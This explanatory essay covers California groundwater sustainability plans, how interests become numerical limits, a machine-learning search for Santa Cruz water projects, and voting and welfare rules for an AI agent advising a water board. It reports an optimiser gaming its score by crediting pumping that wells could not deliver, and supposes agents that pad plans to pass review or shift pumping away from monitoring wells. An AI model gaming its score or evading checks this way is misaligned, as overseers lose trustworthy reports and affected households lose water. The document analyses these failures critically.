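In *Stakeholder integration predicts better outcomes from groundwater sustainability policy*, Perrone, Rohde and colleagues (2023) tested whether groups are better protected when groundwater plans integrate them more fully. They read 108 plans and scored how well each one engaged farms, households and ecosystems, described them, analysed the effects of depletion on them and took action to support them. Each group received a score from zero to two on each of these four components. Only 9% of the plans scored above zero on every component for all three groups.

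They then compared each well's depth with the plan's minimum threshold, the water level below which harm is considered possible under the plan. A well counted as protected if it was within about 1.5 miles of a monitoring well and reached deeper than the threshold set there. For ecosystems, they used measures such as the depth of plant roots.

| | Has a monitoring well within 1.5 miles | Protected | Protected if the distance is 2.5 miles |
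|---|---|---|---|
| Farm wells | 49% | 40% | 64% |
| Household wells | 49% | 37% | 59% |
| Ecosystems | 42% | 9% | 15% |

The plans leave 63% of household wells unprotected. About four fifths of those wells have no monitoring well nearby, so the study has no data on how far the plans would let their water fall. Among household wells close to a monitoring well, 76% were deep enough, compared with 81% of farm wells. The figure for ecosystems was much lower, at 21%. The 63% figure therefore reflects missing measurements more than limits that agencies knew would dry out household wells, although an agency can't enforce a limit where it measures nothing.

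Owen cites a 2020 Water Foundation study that predicted the first plans would leave at least 46,000 people, and possibly as many as 127,000, with less water or none. The state later rejected most of the plans from the San Joaquin Valley, so the revised ones may do less harm.

Plans that better represented households and ecosystems also tended to protect them better. Perrone and colleagues divided the plans into thirds by their total score for each group. On average, plans in the lowest third protected 26% of household wells, compared with 47% in the highest third. For ecosystems, the figures were 6% and 19%. For farm wells, they were 41% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

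Household wells were better protected where a plan analysed the effects on them or took action for them. Neither engaging households nor describing them had a significant link with protection. Ecosystems did better where a plan engaged their advocates, so consultation may help some groups but not be enough for others.

None of this proves that including a group improves its protection. A board that already cares about household wells will probably both write more about them and set safer limits. The researchers could score only what the plans said, not influence that the plans didn't record. They suggest that farmers do well whatever the text says because farm interests already hold seats. Well depth is a simpler explanation for part of the gap, since irrigation wells are usually deeper than household wells.

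Owen faces a similar difficulty. Landowner voting is most common in the San Joaquin Valley, where the state also rejected the most plans, but the valley already had the most severe overdraft. Owen accepts that boards elected by all residents might have made the same choices.

The plans protected 34% of household wells in disadvantaged communities and 38% elsewhere. No plan scored highly for its treatment of these communities, so the researchers could not tell whether better treatment would have helped them. Small farms scored lower than agriculture as a whole on every component, but no one had mapped their wells, so the researchers could not measure how many of those wells the plans protected.

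### The case for small farms

The University of California Small Farms Network and Community Alliance with Family Farmers set out to fill some of that gap. Their July 2026 report draws on three years of outreach to small farmers, interviews with 12 outreach specialists, plans and other documents, and two surveys. One survey had more than 300 respondents in 51 counties, and the other received about 60 answers to a typical question.

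Farms of up to 50 acres make up 61% of California's farms but only 3% of its harvested acres. In the badly overdrafted Tule and Tulare Lake subbasins, more than 40% of pumpers use about 1% of the water. If agencies there exempted all of these pumpers from cuts, everyone else would have to cut by only about 1% more than planned.

Many of these farmers are hard for an agency to reach. More than half of those who met an outreach specialist had not heard of SGMA before. In the smaller survey, 57% rented at least some of their land and 44% preferred to communicate in a language other than English. One agency postponed a hearing on a new charge because many farmers could not read their ballots without a Spanish translation. In Merced County, a farmer received a large, unexpected bill from her GSA and did not know what it was for. She accepted it once an outreach specialist explained it, but even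 after several hours of trying, the specialist could not find out how the agency had calculated the amount.

The report argues that people should treat the widespread loss of small farms as a "seventh undesirable result". Ngodoo Atume, one of its authors, repeated the argument in Water Talk's *Small Farms and Groundwater Policy in CA* (2026). The report asks agencies to plan for the risk, for instance by setting up committees of small farmers whose recommendations reach the board's agenda and finding a way to hear from tenants. It expressly does not ask the legislature to amend SGMA, but it does ask for one change to voting, so that each voter in a water or irrigation district would have one vote.

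Unlike the six harms that the act lists, the seventh result need not be an effect of groundwater conditions. A small farm may close because of a fee, or the cost of following a rule, that its larger neighbour can easily afford, even while the water table recovers. An agency could therefore meet every physical target and still lose its small farms. Deciding which closures to count would also be hard, because small farms face rising costs and competition for land whatever a GSA does.

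The surveys show that farmers fear having to close, but not how many farms SGMA will close. Most of the farmers in the smaller survey worried that they might have to shut down (the report gives both 85% and three in four). The organisers recruited them through farm visits, focus groups and conferences, so they may not be typical. The groups behind the report support small farms, and they write only that such farms "likely" contribute little to overdraft, since nobody has measured the contribution statewide. The evidence that agencies overlook tenants does not depend on the survey, because agencies tie their notices, ballots and online accounts to land ownership.

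### When an AI agent serves the board

An AI agent that advises a groundwater sustainability agency would work from system instructions, the standing text that defines a language model's job. Whoever writes these instructions is a principal, while a household whose well may fail is only an affected party unless someone lets it help write them.

The same four positions apply when an agent manages the groundwater. A party with a vote can help change the agent's instructions. A party with a right to be consulted can send comments, which the agent may summarise and the board may ignore. A party protected by a rule would have a limit that the agent must respect and the board cannot delete. A party with none of these may be missing from the agent's data. For example, about half of California's household wells would be missing if an agent covered only those within 1.5 miles of the plans' monitoring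 wells.

Suppose that the orchard company controls the board in the example basin. It instructs the agent to reduce pumping to 60,000 acre-feet while cutting the company's pumping as little as possible. The agent recommends cutting all 25,000 acre-feet that the small farms pump and 5,000 of the town's, which leaves the company's pumping unchanged. This plan balances the basin, and the agent has followed its instructions exactly and hidden nothing. In California, the small farms could invoke their water rights against such a plan, but the law would then be protecting them, not the agent's loyalty to its operator.

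Alignment means getting an AI system to act in line with people's intentions or values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that a system can be well aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another, so we can't say whether it is aligned without specifying for whom. Misalignment can come from an objective that fails to capture what a principal wants, from information that the principal lacks, or from conflict among principals. Fixing one of these does not necessarily fix the others. The orchard company's agent has a suitable objective and can be fully open with the board, yet it still fails the small farms.

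LaCroix uses "principal" to include everyone a system affects. This draws attention to people designers might ignore, but calling a household a principal gives it no power over the system's instructions. The narrower meaning makes it easier to see who has that power.

There is a serious case for aligning an agent with its operator and leaving the rest to government. A GSA is a public body with legal duties, open meetings and state oversight. An agent that overruled its board to help households would be deciding for itself whose interests count, and nobody could vote it out if it chose badly. It also could not just follow values that everyone shares. LaCroix argues that people agree only on values as abstract as fairness or welfare, which are too vague to serve as an objective.

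This argument depends on the operator answering to the people it affects, and the record under SGMA shows that it often doesn't. Many renters cannot vote for the district boards that regulate their water, and the duty to consider their interests doesn't guarantee them any particular result. An agent loyal to such a board would carry out the board's priorities more efficiently, whether or not they were fair. An adviser therefore has to be aligned with its operator to be useful, but that alignment isn't enough to make it fair. Protection for the people affected has to come from rules that bind the operator or from giving them a share in its decisions. The same agent would be safer serving a board with reserved seats and firm limits on harm to household wells.

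Some philosophers propose that an AI system should count as aligned if everyone accepts the procedure that chose its objective, even if they dislike the result. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure can still produce a poor objective, and that people with more power and expertise will have more influence over it. LaCroix's argument is conceptual, but California offers an example of the second problem. Public hearings there are open to everyone, but they do little for farmers who have never heard of the groundwater law.

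An agent could also make consultation less meaningful. The plans that Perrone and colleagues read averaged about 1,500 pages, and a language model could easily add more. If a board told an agent to write a plan that would pass review, the agent could describe every tenant, household and wetland in detail without changing any limits. In the plans that people wrote, describing households was not significantly linked to protecting their wells. Reviewers would need to check how many wells of each kind an agent's plan would leave dry, however thoroughly it discussed their owners.

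## Turning interests into numerical limits for an optimiser

A reviewer can count the wells that a plan would leave dry only if the plan states how far the water level may fall and where. An optimiser, a program that searches many possible plans for those with the best score, needs the same numbers because it can take a household's well into account only through something it can calculate. California's groundwater plans already contain such numbers because the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA) requires local agencies to express six kinds of harm as measurements.

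### From six harms to numbers

The act calls these harms undesirable results. The local agency decides how severe each one must be to count, but the California Department of Water Resources' *GSP Emergency Regulations, Article 5 Plan Contents, Sub 3* (2018) prescribes what the agency must measure.

| Undesirable result | What the limit measures |
|---|---|
| Long-term lowering of groundwater levels | Height of the water at a given place |
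| Loss of stored groundwater | Total volume that users can withdraw |
| Seawater intrusion | Position of the line where chloride, a component of sea salt, reaches a set concentration |
| Worse water quality | Number of supply wells, volume of water or position of a line beyond a set concentration |
| Sinking land | Rate and extent of the sinking |
| Depletion of connected streams and lakes | Rate or volume of the water that pumping takes from them |

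The agency chooses monitoring sites to represent the basin. At each site it sets a minimum threshold, the value beyond which the harm may occur. It also sets a measurable objective, a safer value in the same unit. It aims to reach this objective within 20 years, with milestones every five years. Suppose the threshold is 100 feet above sea level and the objective is 130 feet. Users could draw the water down by up to 30 feet in a drought and let it recover afterwards. The state calls this gap the margin of operational flexibility.

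A single site below its threshold is not necessarily an undesirable result. The agency also decides which combination of crossings counts as one. For example, if a plan defined an undesirable result as a quarter of all sites crossing their thresholds, a household beside the only failing site could lose its water while the basin still counted as sustainable.

An agency need not set limits for a harm that it shows is absent and unlikely to occur. The California Code of Regulations' *Representative Monitoring* also lets it use water levels as a stand-in for another harm if the two are significantly correlated. This saves money on monitoring, but an optimiser given the stand-in would respond only to water levels. If it proposed a pumping pattern new to the basin, the correlation might no longer hold.

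### Who gains and who loses from 20 feet

The Santa Cruz Mid-County Groundwater Agency, which manages a basin on California's central coast, started from the premise that groundwater should not fall so low that the users above it can't meet their typical demand. The agency describes its method in *Technical Approach for Determining Groundwater Elevation Minimum Threshold*.

For most monitoring wells, the agency took the shallowest nearby well in the same aquifer and estimated how much water must stand in it for the pump to keep up with demand. For a household it assumed 15 gallons a minute, although 10 is typical. It then added 20% for uncertainty and another 20 feet, because owners usually hang the pump that far above the bottom to keep it out of the sediment. If *B* is the elevation of the bottom of the well and *h* the height of water it needs, the threshold *T* is

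*T* = *B* + 20 + 1.2*h*

At SC-11RD, an inland monitoring well, this gave a threshold of 295 feet above sea level. The agency based it on ten household wells, the shallowest of which is 262 feet deep, according to the agency's *Groundwater Sustainability Plan 2025 Periodic Evaluation* (2024).

Suppose the board lowered that threshold by 20 feet, to 275. If the shallowest well needs 40 feet of water above its pump (an invented figure), the old threshold leaves it 48 feet and the new one only 28. The well might still produce some water, but less than the agency assumed its owner would need. Community Water Center's *2024 Well Impact Analysis Update* (2024) classes such a well as "partially dewatered". The 20% margin would cover the full 20 feet only if the well needed at least 100 feet of water. Owners of deeper wells would keep their supply but pay more to lift it.

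The gains would go to users who want to pump more, and to the agency, which could put off cuts or an expensive recharge project. Most of the gain would come only once. Suppose the example basin's aquifer lies under 50,000 acres and drainable water makes up a tenth of its volume. Lowering the water table by 20 feet would release 100,000 acre-feet, enough to cover the annual overdraft of 30,000 acre-feet for a little over three years. After that, users would face the same cut, with less water in the ground. A lower water table might also draw in more water from streams or neighbouring basins, but that would leave less for others.

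Lowering the threshold at another site could harm different people. Thurber Lane Deep, another inland monitoring well, has a threshold of 10 feet below sea level. The agency calculated that nearby households could still meet their needs at 33 feet below, so lowering the limit by 20 feet would leave them enough water. It set the higher limit to avoid too steep a slope in groundwater levels between this site and the coast, where higher levels hold back seawater. A lower threshold would therefore put at risk the people who depend on the coastal wells.

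Some limits leave out the shallowest wells from the start. At a monitoring site called Black, the agency considered 17 nearby wells and based the threshold on the 20th percentile of depth, so about three are shallower than that depth. The choice of percentile, like the choice of base year in the West Basin, looks technical but decides who bears the risk.

### Whether the basins can meet their goals

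In *Modeling future groundwater depletion to evaluate sustainability goals* (2026), Platt, Weingarten and colleagues collected and tested the 2040 water-level goals for 936 monitoring wells in the critically overdrafted subbasins of California's Central Valley. The goals ranged from about 200 feet above the 2020 level to 260 feet below it, and varied widely even between neighbouring subbasins.

The researchers, several of them at the U.S. Geological Survey, then simulated future pumping with a model of the whole valley. According to the study's data release, *MODFLOW-OWHM Used to Evaluate Groundwater Sustainability Goals of the Central Valley, California* (2026), they ran the model with past weather and created four scenarios of higher and lower demand by changing how much water its crops needed.

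With higher demand, 60% to 70% of the wells may miss their 2040 goals. Even with demand at half its 2020 level, nearly 40% would miss them. In the baseline simulations, up to 70% could miss their goals by 2070, because depletion spreads across large connected areas. A local agency can cut its own users' pumping and still lose water to a deeper depression in a neighbouring area. Some goals also require the water level to rise a long way, so stopping its decline isn't enough.

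These are projections, and future weather will differ from the past. A missed goal would not always mean an undesirable result, since each plan defines which combination of crossings counts as one. Platt and colleagues suggest that more recharge or coordinated cuts could help. Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because more than a third of the wells fall short even when demand is halved.

When some limits cannot be reached, an optimiser will find no acceptable plan if its designers treat every limit as absolute. If they instead penalise each miss, it will return a plan that misses the limits with the smallest penalties. For example, if the penalty is the number of failed wells, the optimiser will tend to save the wells that need the least help and let the worst ones fail. Officials would need to decide in advance which limits may be missed, because otherwise the choice will depend on the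 scoring formula.

### A search for water projects in Santa Cruz

In *Machine Learning Guided Optimization (MLGO) of Water Management Options* (2025), Wickham, Bayley and Tana used machine learning to search for projects that would keep the Santa Cruz basin within its limits. The three are water consultants, and the groundwater agency funded their research through a state grant.

The basin's aquifers are connected to the ocean, so overpumping can draw in seawater. The Soquel Creek Water District relies entirely on groundwater. In a normal year, the city of Santa Cruz takes most of its water from streams and a reservoir and only about 5% from its wells in this basin, but it needs the wells much more in a drought.

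The consultants considered three ways to increase the supply. The city could inject treated river water into the aquifer in wet months and pump it out in dry ones, a method called aquifer storage and recovery. The district could expand Pure Water Soquel, a project that purifies wastewater and injects it near the coast. The existing plant began refilling the basin on December 1, 2025, according to WateReuse (2026). The city and the district could also send each other water through a pipeline.

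These projects had 116 adjustable settings, including where to put new wells, how deep to make them and how much each should pump or inject. For instance, the district could add up to three injection wells at any of 23 sites. One run of a groundwater simulator can take hours or days, so nobody could test every combination.

The search began with five scenarios that the staff had designed. Machine-learning models were trained on an archive of each scenario's settings and results to predict settings from results. Given the results the staff wanted, such as no water shortage and no crossed thresholds, the models predicted the settings most likely to produce them.

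A script turned those settings into monthly volumes of pumping and injection. The groundwater simulator then calculated water levels from 2023 to 2075, assuming a climate much warmer and drier than the past. Another script measured the results and added them to the archive, and the models trained again on the larger set. Even a bad proposal was useful, because the simulation showed what was wrong with it. In a simple demonstration, the same method started with poor guesses at ten random numbers and eventually found them all, using only the size of its error after each attempt.

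The search ran for months and produced 3,407 scenarios. The staff widened it in stages, from the projects already planned to larger expansions of both injection schemes. Scores usually got worse when a new stage began and improved as the archive filled up. The system was advisory; it chose which plans to simulate but did not control any real pumps.

### What the summary score treats as equal

The team gave the optimiser 57 criteria in three groups. Each one measured a failure, so the best possible value was zero.

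| Group | What the criteria measured |
|---|---|
| Sustainability | How far and how long water levels fell below the thresholds for seawater, streams and groundwater levels |
| Feasibility | How far injection raised water above a workable level, and how often wells could not pump the assigned amount |
| Supply | The total shortage over the whole simulation, and the shortage in the worst month |

To compare scenarios, the team added the three groups together. The groups used different units, so it first divided each by the largest value found in any scenario, leaving out the extreme 5% at each end. If *S*, *F* and *U* are the totals for sustainability, feasibility and unmet demand, the score is

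Score = *S*/*S*ₘₐₓ + *F*/*F*ₘₐₓ + *U*/*U*ₘₐₓ

A lower score is better. Wickham and colleagues used the score to track the search's progress, and they compare it to an objective function, the formula that an optimiser minimises.

Adding the groups equally still sets an exchange rate between them. Let a foot-month be one foot below a threshold for one month. Suppose the largest sustainability failure is 1,000 foot-months and the largest shortage is 10 billion gallons. A shortage of one billion gallons then adds 0.1 to the score, as much as 100 foot-months below the thresholds. If the search happened to produce worse scenarios, with failures of up to 2,000 foot-months, the same shortage would count as much as 200 foot-months, so water levels would matter half as much even though nobody's priorities had changed.

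The sum also lets a plan make up for crossing a threshold by delivering more water. Suppose one scenario crosses several thresholds but has no shortage, and scores 0.3. Another stays above every threshold but leaves a shortage, and scores 0.4. The first ranks higher, even though the thresholds are meant to be limits. The team could have avoided this by discarding every scenario that crossed a threshold and ranking the rest by supply. Its final choices did respect the thresholds in the simulations, so people applied a stricter standard than the one built into the score.

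Supply makes up a third of the score but appears to account for only two of the 57 criteria, while more than 50 others share the remaining two thirds. Totals can also hide who is affected. If the sustainability group is a plain sum, ten sites that are each one foot too low count the same as one site that is ten feet too low, although the second outcome is much worse for a household beside that one site.

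### Interests with no criterion

The supply criteria reflected the city's needs in particular. According to the agency's evaluation, the goal was to keep the basin sustainable while meeting as much of the city's demand as possible. The district would supply the city with groundwater in dry periods, but no criterion measured whether the district's customers got a fair return.

There was also no criterion for cost, so an extra well that slightly reduced the shortage could improve the score no matter how much it added to water bills. Only the limit on new infrastructure, which the staff set at each stage, restrained spending within the search.

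Household well owners had no criterion of their own, though the thresholds gave them some protection. The county's records show 1,131 household wells in the basin's main aquifers, all but 14 of them in the mountains. In 2021, state officials asked the agency to estimate how many such wells its thresholds would harm. The agency said it couldn't do this for the mountain wells because ground and water levels there vary too much within a few hundred feet. It also pointed out that water levels in the area had been fairly stable. Another 73 household wells draw on smaller water sources that the agency does not manage, so no threshold applies to them.

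The search covered only three of the six undesirable results: seawater intrusion, stream depletion and falling groundwater levels. It had no separate criterion for stored water, water quality or sinking land. It measured stream depletion by water levels in nearby wells, which are easier to simulate than the survival of young salmon and steelhead trout but are only a rough guide to it.

The team also ran the search with a single climate projection, so the scores could not show whether a plan would work in other possible climates. Wickham and colleagues suggest testing each plan in several climates in future searches.

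The agency did plan to examine costs, permits, water quality, and social and legal needs later, according to its *Optimization Study Groundwater Modeling* (2024), but only for the four plans chosen from the search. A cheaper plan that left the city slightly short of water in a few years might never reach that stage.

### How impossible pumping earned good scores

Partway through the search, the optimiser began giving excellent scores to plans that pumped very large volumes of water. The staff examined these plans and found that the wells could not deliver that much. The plans scored well because of a mismatch between two programs.

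One program divided water among the projects and calculated how much of the demand they would meet. The groundwater simulator then calculated the effect on water levels. If a plan assigned a well more pumping than the surrounding aquifer could supply, the simulator automatically reduced the amount, which is sensible because a real well can't pump water that doesn't reach it. But the supply figure still included the full amount.

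Suppose a plan assigns 100 acre-feet a month to a well that can deliver only 60. The supply calculation counts all 100 as delivered to the city, while the simulator removes only 60 from the aquifer. The other 40 reduce the calculated shortage without lowering the water table. Raising the assignment to 150 would add another 50 acre-feet of nonexistent supply, and the simulator would still remove only 60.

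The optimiser could exploit this error without understanding wells. Its models learned which settings went with good results, and the archive accumulated plans that benefited from the error. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means achieving a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. If the staff had trusted the ranking, the city could have built a drought plan around water that its wells would never produce.

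The faulty plans had some of the best scores, so the scores alone could not reveal the problem. The staff noticed it when they reviewed the plans themselves. They then had the software record when wells fell short of their assigned pumping, and made zero shortfalls one of the criteria. They also added these shortfalls to the records of earlier scenarios so that the models would not keep learning from the faulty scores. After that, the optimiser largely avoided such plans.

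The new criterion catches the error the staff had already found. A broader safeguard would, in every scenario, compare the water credited to users with the water removed from the aquifer, and reject any plan where the two differ. That would expose similar mismatches even if nobody had anticipated their cause.

Some flaws can arise even when the software works correctly. Because the score measured water levels only at monitoring sites, a plan could improve it by moving pumping to places where no monitoring well would record the decline. Wickham and colleagues do not report that this happened. The risk would be greater in basins with few monitoring wells, like many of those Perrone and colleagues studied.

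The rules can also change during a search. A later change in water rights reduced how much river water the city could inject in dry periods. This time the team left the old scenarios in the archive unchanged. The optimiser continued to perform well, but Wickham and colleagues think the outdated records almost certainly made its predictions less accurate.

### What people decided

People chose the thresholds, the criteria, the possible well sites and the climate projection. They decided which projects the optimiser could expand at each stage, adjusted its models when progress stalled and gave more computing time to those that seemed most useful. They also reviewed the results throughout, since the most informative scenarios did not always come at the end of a stage.

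The project team selected the four final plans for further study to represent four levels of new construction, rather than simply taking the four with the best scores. It passed over two other options that were also feasible and sustainable in the simulations. In the worst drought year, the city would need 1,110 million gallons (about 3,400 acre-feet) from these projects to avoid a shortage.

| Alternative | Additions to the planned projects | From stored water (million gallons) | From the district (million gallons) | Remaining shortage (million gallons) | Years with a shortage |
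|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfers through the existing pipeline | 425 | 260 | 425 | 40% |
| B | One storage well and a larger pipeline | 490 | 330 | 290 | 30% |
| C | As B, plus one well to inject more purified water | 590 | 520 | 0 | 0% |
| D | Two storage wells, a larger pipeline and two wells to inject more purified water | 710 | 400 | 0 | 0% |

Alternatives C and D ended the city's shortage in the simulations, but they would require the most construction. In the worst year, C would also take twice as much water from the district as A would. The choice among the alternatives therefore depends on how people weigh reliable water for the city against construction costs and the district's interests, and the score had no terms for the last two.

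The project team got a new idea from the optimiser's scenarios, which was to inject purified water near the city's storage wells so that the two projects support each other. Staff then refined the idea by hand, and both C and D use it. Wickham and colleagues did not compare their method with a conventional optimiser, so it is unclear whether another program would have found the same idea or found it faster.

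The agency described the four alternatives as options for further study and made no immediate change to its groundwater plan. In November 2025 a resident threatened to sue the agency for not repeating its 2017 survey of the boundary between fresh and salt water, according to the agency's *Agenda Packet* (2025). She argued that the consultants' modelling could not be accurate without a new survey.

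## Combining several parties' interests in one objective

The Santa Cruz consultants added up their criteria, but there are other ways to combine what different users want. When a basin has too little water, the choice of method largely decides who gets less than they need. Before an agent can divide the example basin's 60,000 acre-feet among the orchard company, the small farms and the town, someone has to give it a rule for ranking the possible divisions.

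### Divisions that waste nothing

A division is *Pareto efficient* if no other possible division would make one party better off without making another worse off. Assume that each party in the example basin cares only about its own water and has no use for more than it pumps now. Giving the company 30,000 acre-feet, the farms 15,000 and the town 10,000 is then inefficient, because 5,000 acre-feet stay in the ground while the town still wants them. (If a wetland counted as a party, leaving that water in the ground might not be a waste.)

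Any division that uses the whole yield and gives nobody more than they want is efficient. If the water is divided in steps of 1,000 acre-feet, 361 divisions qualify, including some that give the farms nothing and some that give the town nothing. Efficiency is a reasonable minimum to ask of an agent, but it settles almost none of the dispute.

### Five rules and what they give each user

In the formulas below, *x* is the water a party receives, *d* its present use, *v* the value of an acre-foot to that party, and *Y* the sustainable yield. The subscripts 1, 2 and 3 stand for the company, the farms and the town. No party may receive more than its present use.

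| Rule | Aim | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Most value in total, with each party's value multiplied by a weight *w* | Maximise *w*₁*v*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃*x*₃ |
| Nash bargaining | Largest product of gains over what each party would get without a deal, its fallback *f* | Maximise (*x*₁ − *f*₁)(*x*₂ − *f*₂)(*x*₃ − *f*₃) |
| Maximin | Best result for the worst-off party | Maximise the smallest of *x*₁/*d*₁, *x*₂/*d*₂ and *x*₃/*d*₃ |
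| Proportional cuts | Same percentage cut for everyone | *x* = *d* × *Y*/(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃) for each party |
| Drinking water first | Full supply for the town, proportional cuts for the rest | *x*₃ = *d*₃; for the others, *x* = *d* × (*Y* − *d*₃)/(*d*₁ + *d*₂) |

All five give efficient divisions of the example basin, but very different ones.

| Rule | Company (thousand acre-feet) | Small farms (thousand acre-feet) | Town (thousand acre-feet) | Total value ($ million a year) |
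|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights (highest total value) | 45 | 0 | 15 | 33.0 |
| Proportional cuts, or maximin on the share of demand met | 33.3 | 16.7 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Drinking water first | 30 | 15 | 15 | 30.8 |
| Nash bargaining, fallback of zero for everyone | 22.5 | 22.5 | 15 | 29.6 |
| Nash bargaining, fallbacks of 30, 5 and 5 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 29.3 |

An agent that maximizes total value serves the town first, because water is worth $1,000 an acre-foot to the town. Water is worth $400 an acre-foot to the company, so the company gets the remaining 45,000 acre-feet. The farms get nothing, because water is worth only $250 an acre-foot to them.

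Raising the farms' weight, *w*, has no effect until it passes 1.6, because an acre-foot adds 250 × *w* to the score if it goes to the farms and 400 if it goes to the company. At a weight of 1.5 the farms get no water, and at 1.7 they get all 25,000 acre-feet they ask for, which reduces the company's share to 20,000. A board therefore could not give the farms 10,000 acre-feet by adjusting the weight.

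This jump comes from assuming that every acre-foot is worth the same to a given user. Suppose instead that the farms' first 5,000 acre-feet keep trees alive and are worth $650 each, while the other 20,000 are worth $150 each. The average is still $250, but maximizing the unweighted sum now gives the farms those first 5,000. A designer who gives an agent only average values can therefore cause it to cut off a user's most valuable water.

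The result of maximin depends on how the agent measures who is worst off. If it uses the share of demand met, maximin gives the same result as proportional cuts. If it uses dollars, the farms are always worst off, since even a full supply earns them only $6.25 million, so they get their full 25,000 acre-feet. Maximin then ranks all divisions of the remaining water equally. The usual way to break the tie is to help the next worst-off party, a rule the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls leximin. This gives the company 25,000 acre-feet and the town 10,000.

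The bargaining rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, chooses the allocation that gives the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. The product is largest when all parties gain equally, unless one of them already has all it wants. With a fallback of zero, equal shares would be 20,000 each, but the town needs only 15,000, so the other two share the spare 5,000 equally and get 22,500 each. The rule needs no prices, because doubling the value of one party's gains doubles every product and leaves the ranking of allocations unchanged. The parties can therefore use it even when they can't agree what water is worth.

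The result depends heavily on the fallbacks, though. If the talks failed, the company might still get 30,000 acre-feet from its deep wells, while the farms and the town got 5,000 each from their shallow ones. A deal would add 20,000, which the three would split equally. The town ends up with less than it needs because its wells are shallow. Every extra 1,000 acre-feet in the company's fallback would raise its final share by 667, so it could gain by drilling deeper before the talks began. The rule is more convincing as a prediction of what these parties would accept than as an account of what is fair.

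Proportional cuts avoid both prices and threats, but they treat present use as a fair starting point, as the West Basin settlement did.

California law gives some support to prioritising drinking water. The California Water Commission's *A State Role in Supporting Groundwater Trading with Safeguards for Vulnerable Users* (2022) explains that section 106 of the state's Water Code makes domestic use "the highest use of water", and that section 106.3 recognises a human right to safe and affordable water. The human-right law applies to the Department of Water Resources but not directly to GSAs, according to the Community Water Center. In practice, most household wells are also not subject to allocations, because SGMA treats anyone who pumps two acre-feet a year or less for domestic use as too small to meter, an exemption that does not cover town water systems.

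The town also uses water for lawns and car washes, so not all of its 15,000 acre-feet is drinking water. If only 6,000 acre-feet had priority and everyone shared the remaining shortage in proportion, the town would get 11,800, the company 32,100 and the farms 16,100. The town would get more than 3,000 acre-feet less than if all its water counted as drinking water.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

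In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for weighted sums that does not assume the goal is to maximise total welfare. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are plans whose results depend on chance events such as next year's rain. A party's *utility* is a number attached to each outcome, scaled so that the party always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

*Measure of Morality* (2025) formally sets out the three main premises of Harsanyi's argument. Each party ranks lotteries by expected utility, the planner (here an agency or its agent) does the same, and the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every party is. Together, these premises imply that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant. The weights are positive if the planner must also prefer any lottery that some parties prefer and none oppose.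 Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but others have since proved the result in several ways.

A coin toss illustrates the premises. Plan A gives the company a utility of 10 and the farms 0, plan B does the reverse, and plan C gives each of them 5. Tossing a coin between A and B also gives each party 5 on average, so both are indifferent between the toss and plan C. The premises then require the planner to be indifferent too. It therefore can't rank plan C higher for leaving the two parties equal, and without such adjustments only a weighted sum of their utilities remains.

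Many people would give plan C that credit. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces the debate over fair distribution to the economist Peter Diamond, who objected in 1967 to requiring the planner to follow expected utility. If A and B are equally good, the premises make the coin toss no better than choosing A. Diamond thought the toss could be better because it gives both parties a chance.

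Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned what the theorem means ethically. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose among risks, and the premises don't establish that they measure well-being. Their scale is also arbitrary, so doubling the farms' utilities and halving the farms' weight gives the same ranking. The theorem therefore supports using a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights, but only by adding premises that a planner might reject.

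The theorem also requires the parties to agree on the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to machine learning, notes that it fails when they disagree. Suppose the company expects wet years and the town expects dry ones. Both might welcome a deal that gives the company extra water in wet years and the town extra in dry ones, but only because each expects its own forecast to be right. A planner with a single forecast would have to think at least one of them was mistaken, so it would have little reason to defer to their agreement.

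*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a planner violates the unanimity condition only slightly, its ranking stays close to a weighted sum.

A water agency can best use the theorem as a test. If an agent's objective is not a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and everyone accepts the same forecasts, the designers should be able to name the premise they reject. Concern for equality is a respectable reason to reject one. But the theorem does not justify adding up dollars, because a dollar of profit is not a unit of utility. A family farm close to bankruptcy and a large company could value the same $10,000 very differently.

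### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Three of the divisions above show what can go wrong when an agency tries to avoid weights and utilities by having the parties rank the plans and vote.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Bargaining with unequal fallbacks (36.7) | Proportional cuts (33.3) | Drinking water first (30) |
| Small farms | Proportional cuts (16.7) | Drinking water first (15) | Bargaining with unequal fallbacks (11.7) |
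| Town | Drinking water first (15) | Bargaining with unequal fallbacks (11.7) | Proportional cuts (10) |

With one vote each, the bargained division beats proportional cuts by two to one, proportional cuts beat the drinking-water-first plan, and the drinking-water-first plan beats the bargained division, so no plan beats both of the others. If the parties vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result.

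Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for turning individual rankings into a collective one:

- The method works for any rankings people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
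- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all five.

Arrow's theorem leaves room for a reasonable division because it covers only methods that use rankings alone, with no information about how much anyone gains or loses. It doesn't apply to the weighted sum, which compares the sizes of gains across parties, or to maximin, which compares how well off they are. In the example basin, dollars and shares of demand make these comparisons possible. Arrow thought comparisons of different people's utility had no meaning, and designers don't refute this by choosing dollars as the agent's scale.

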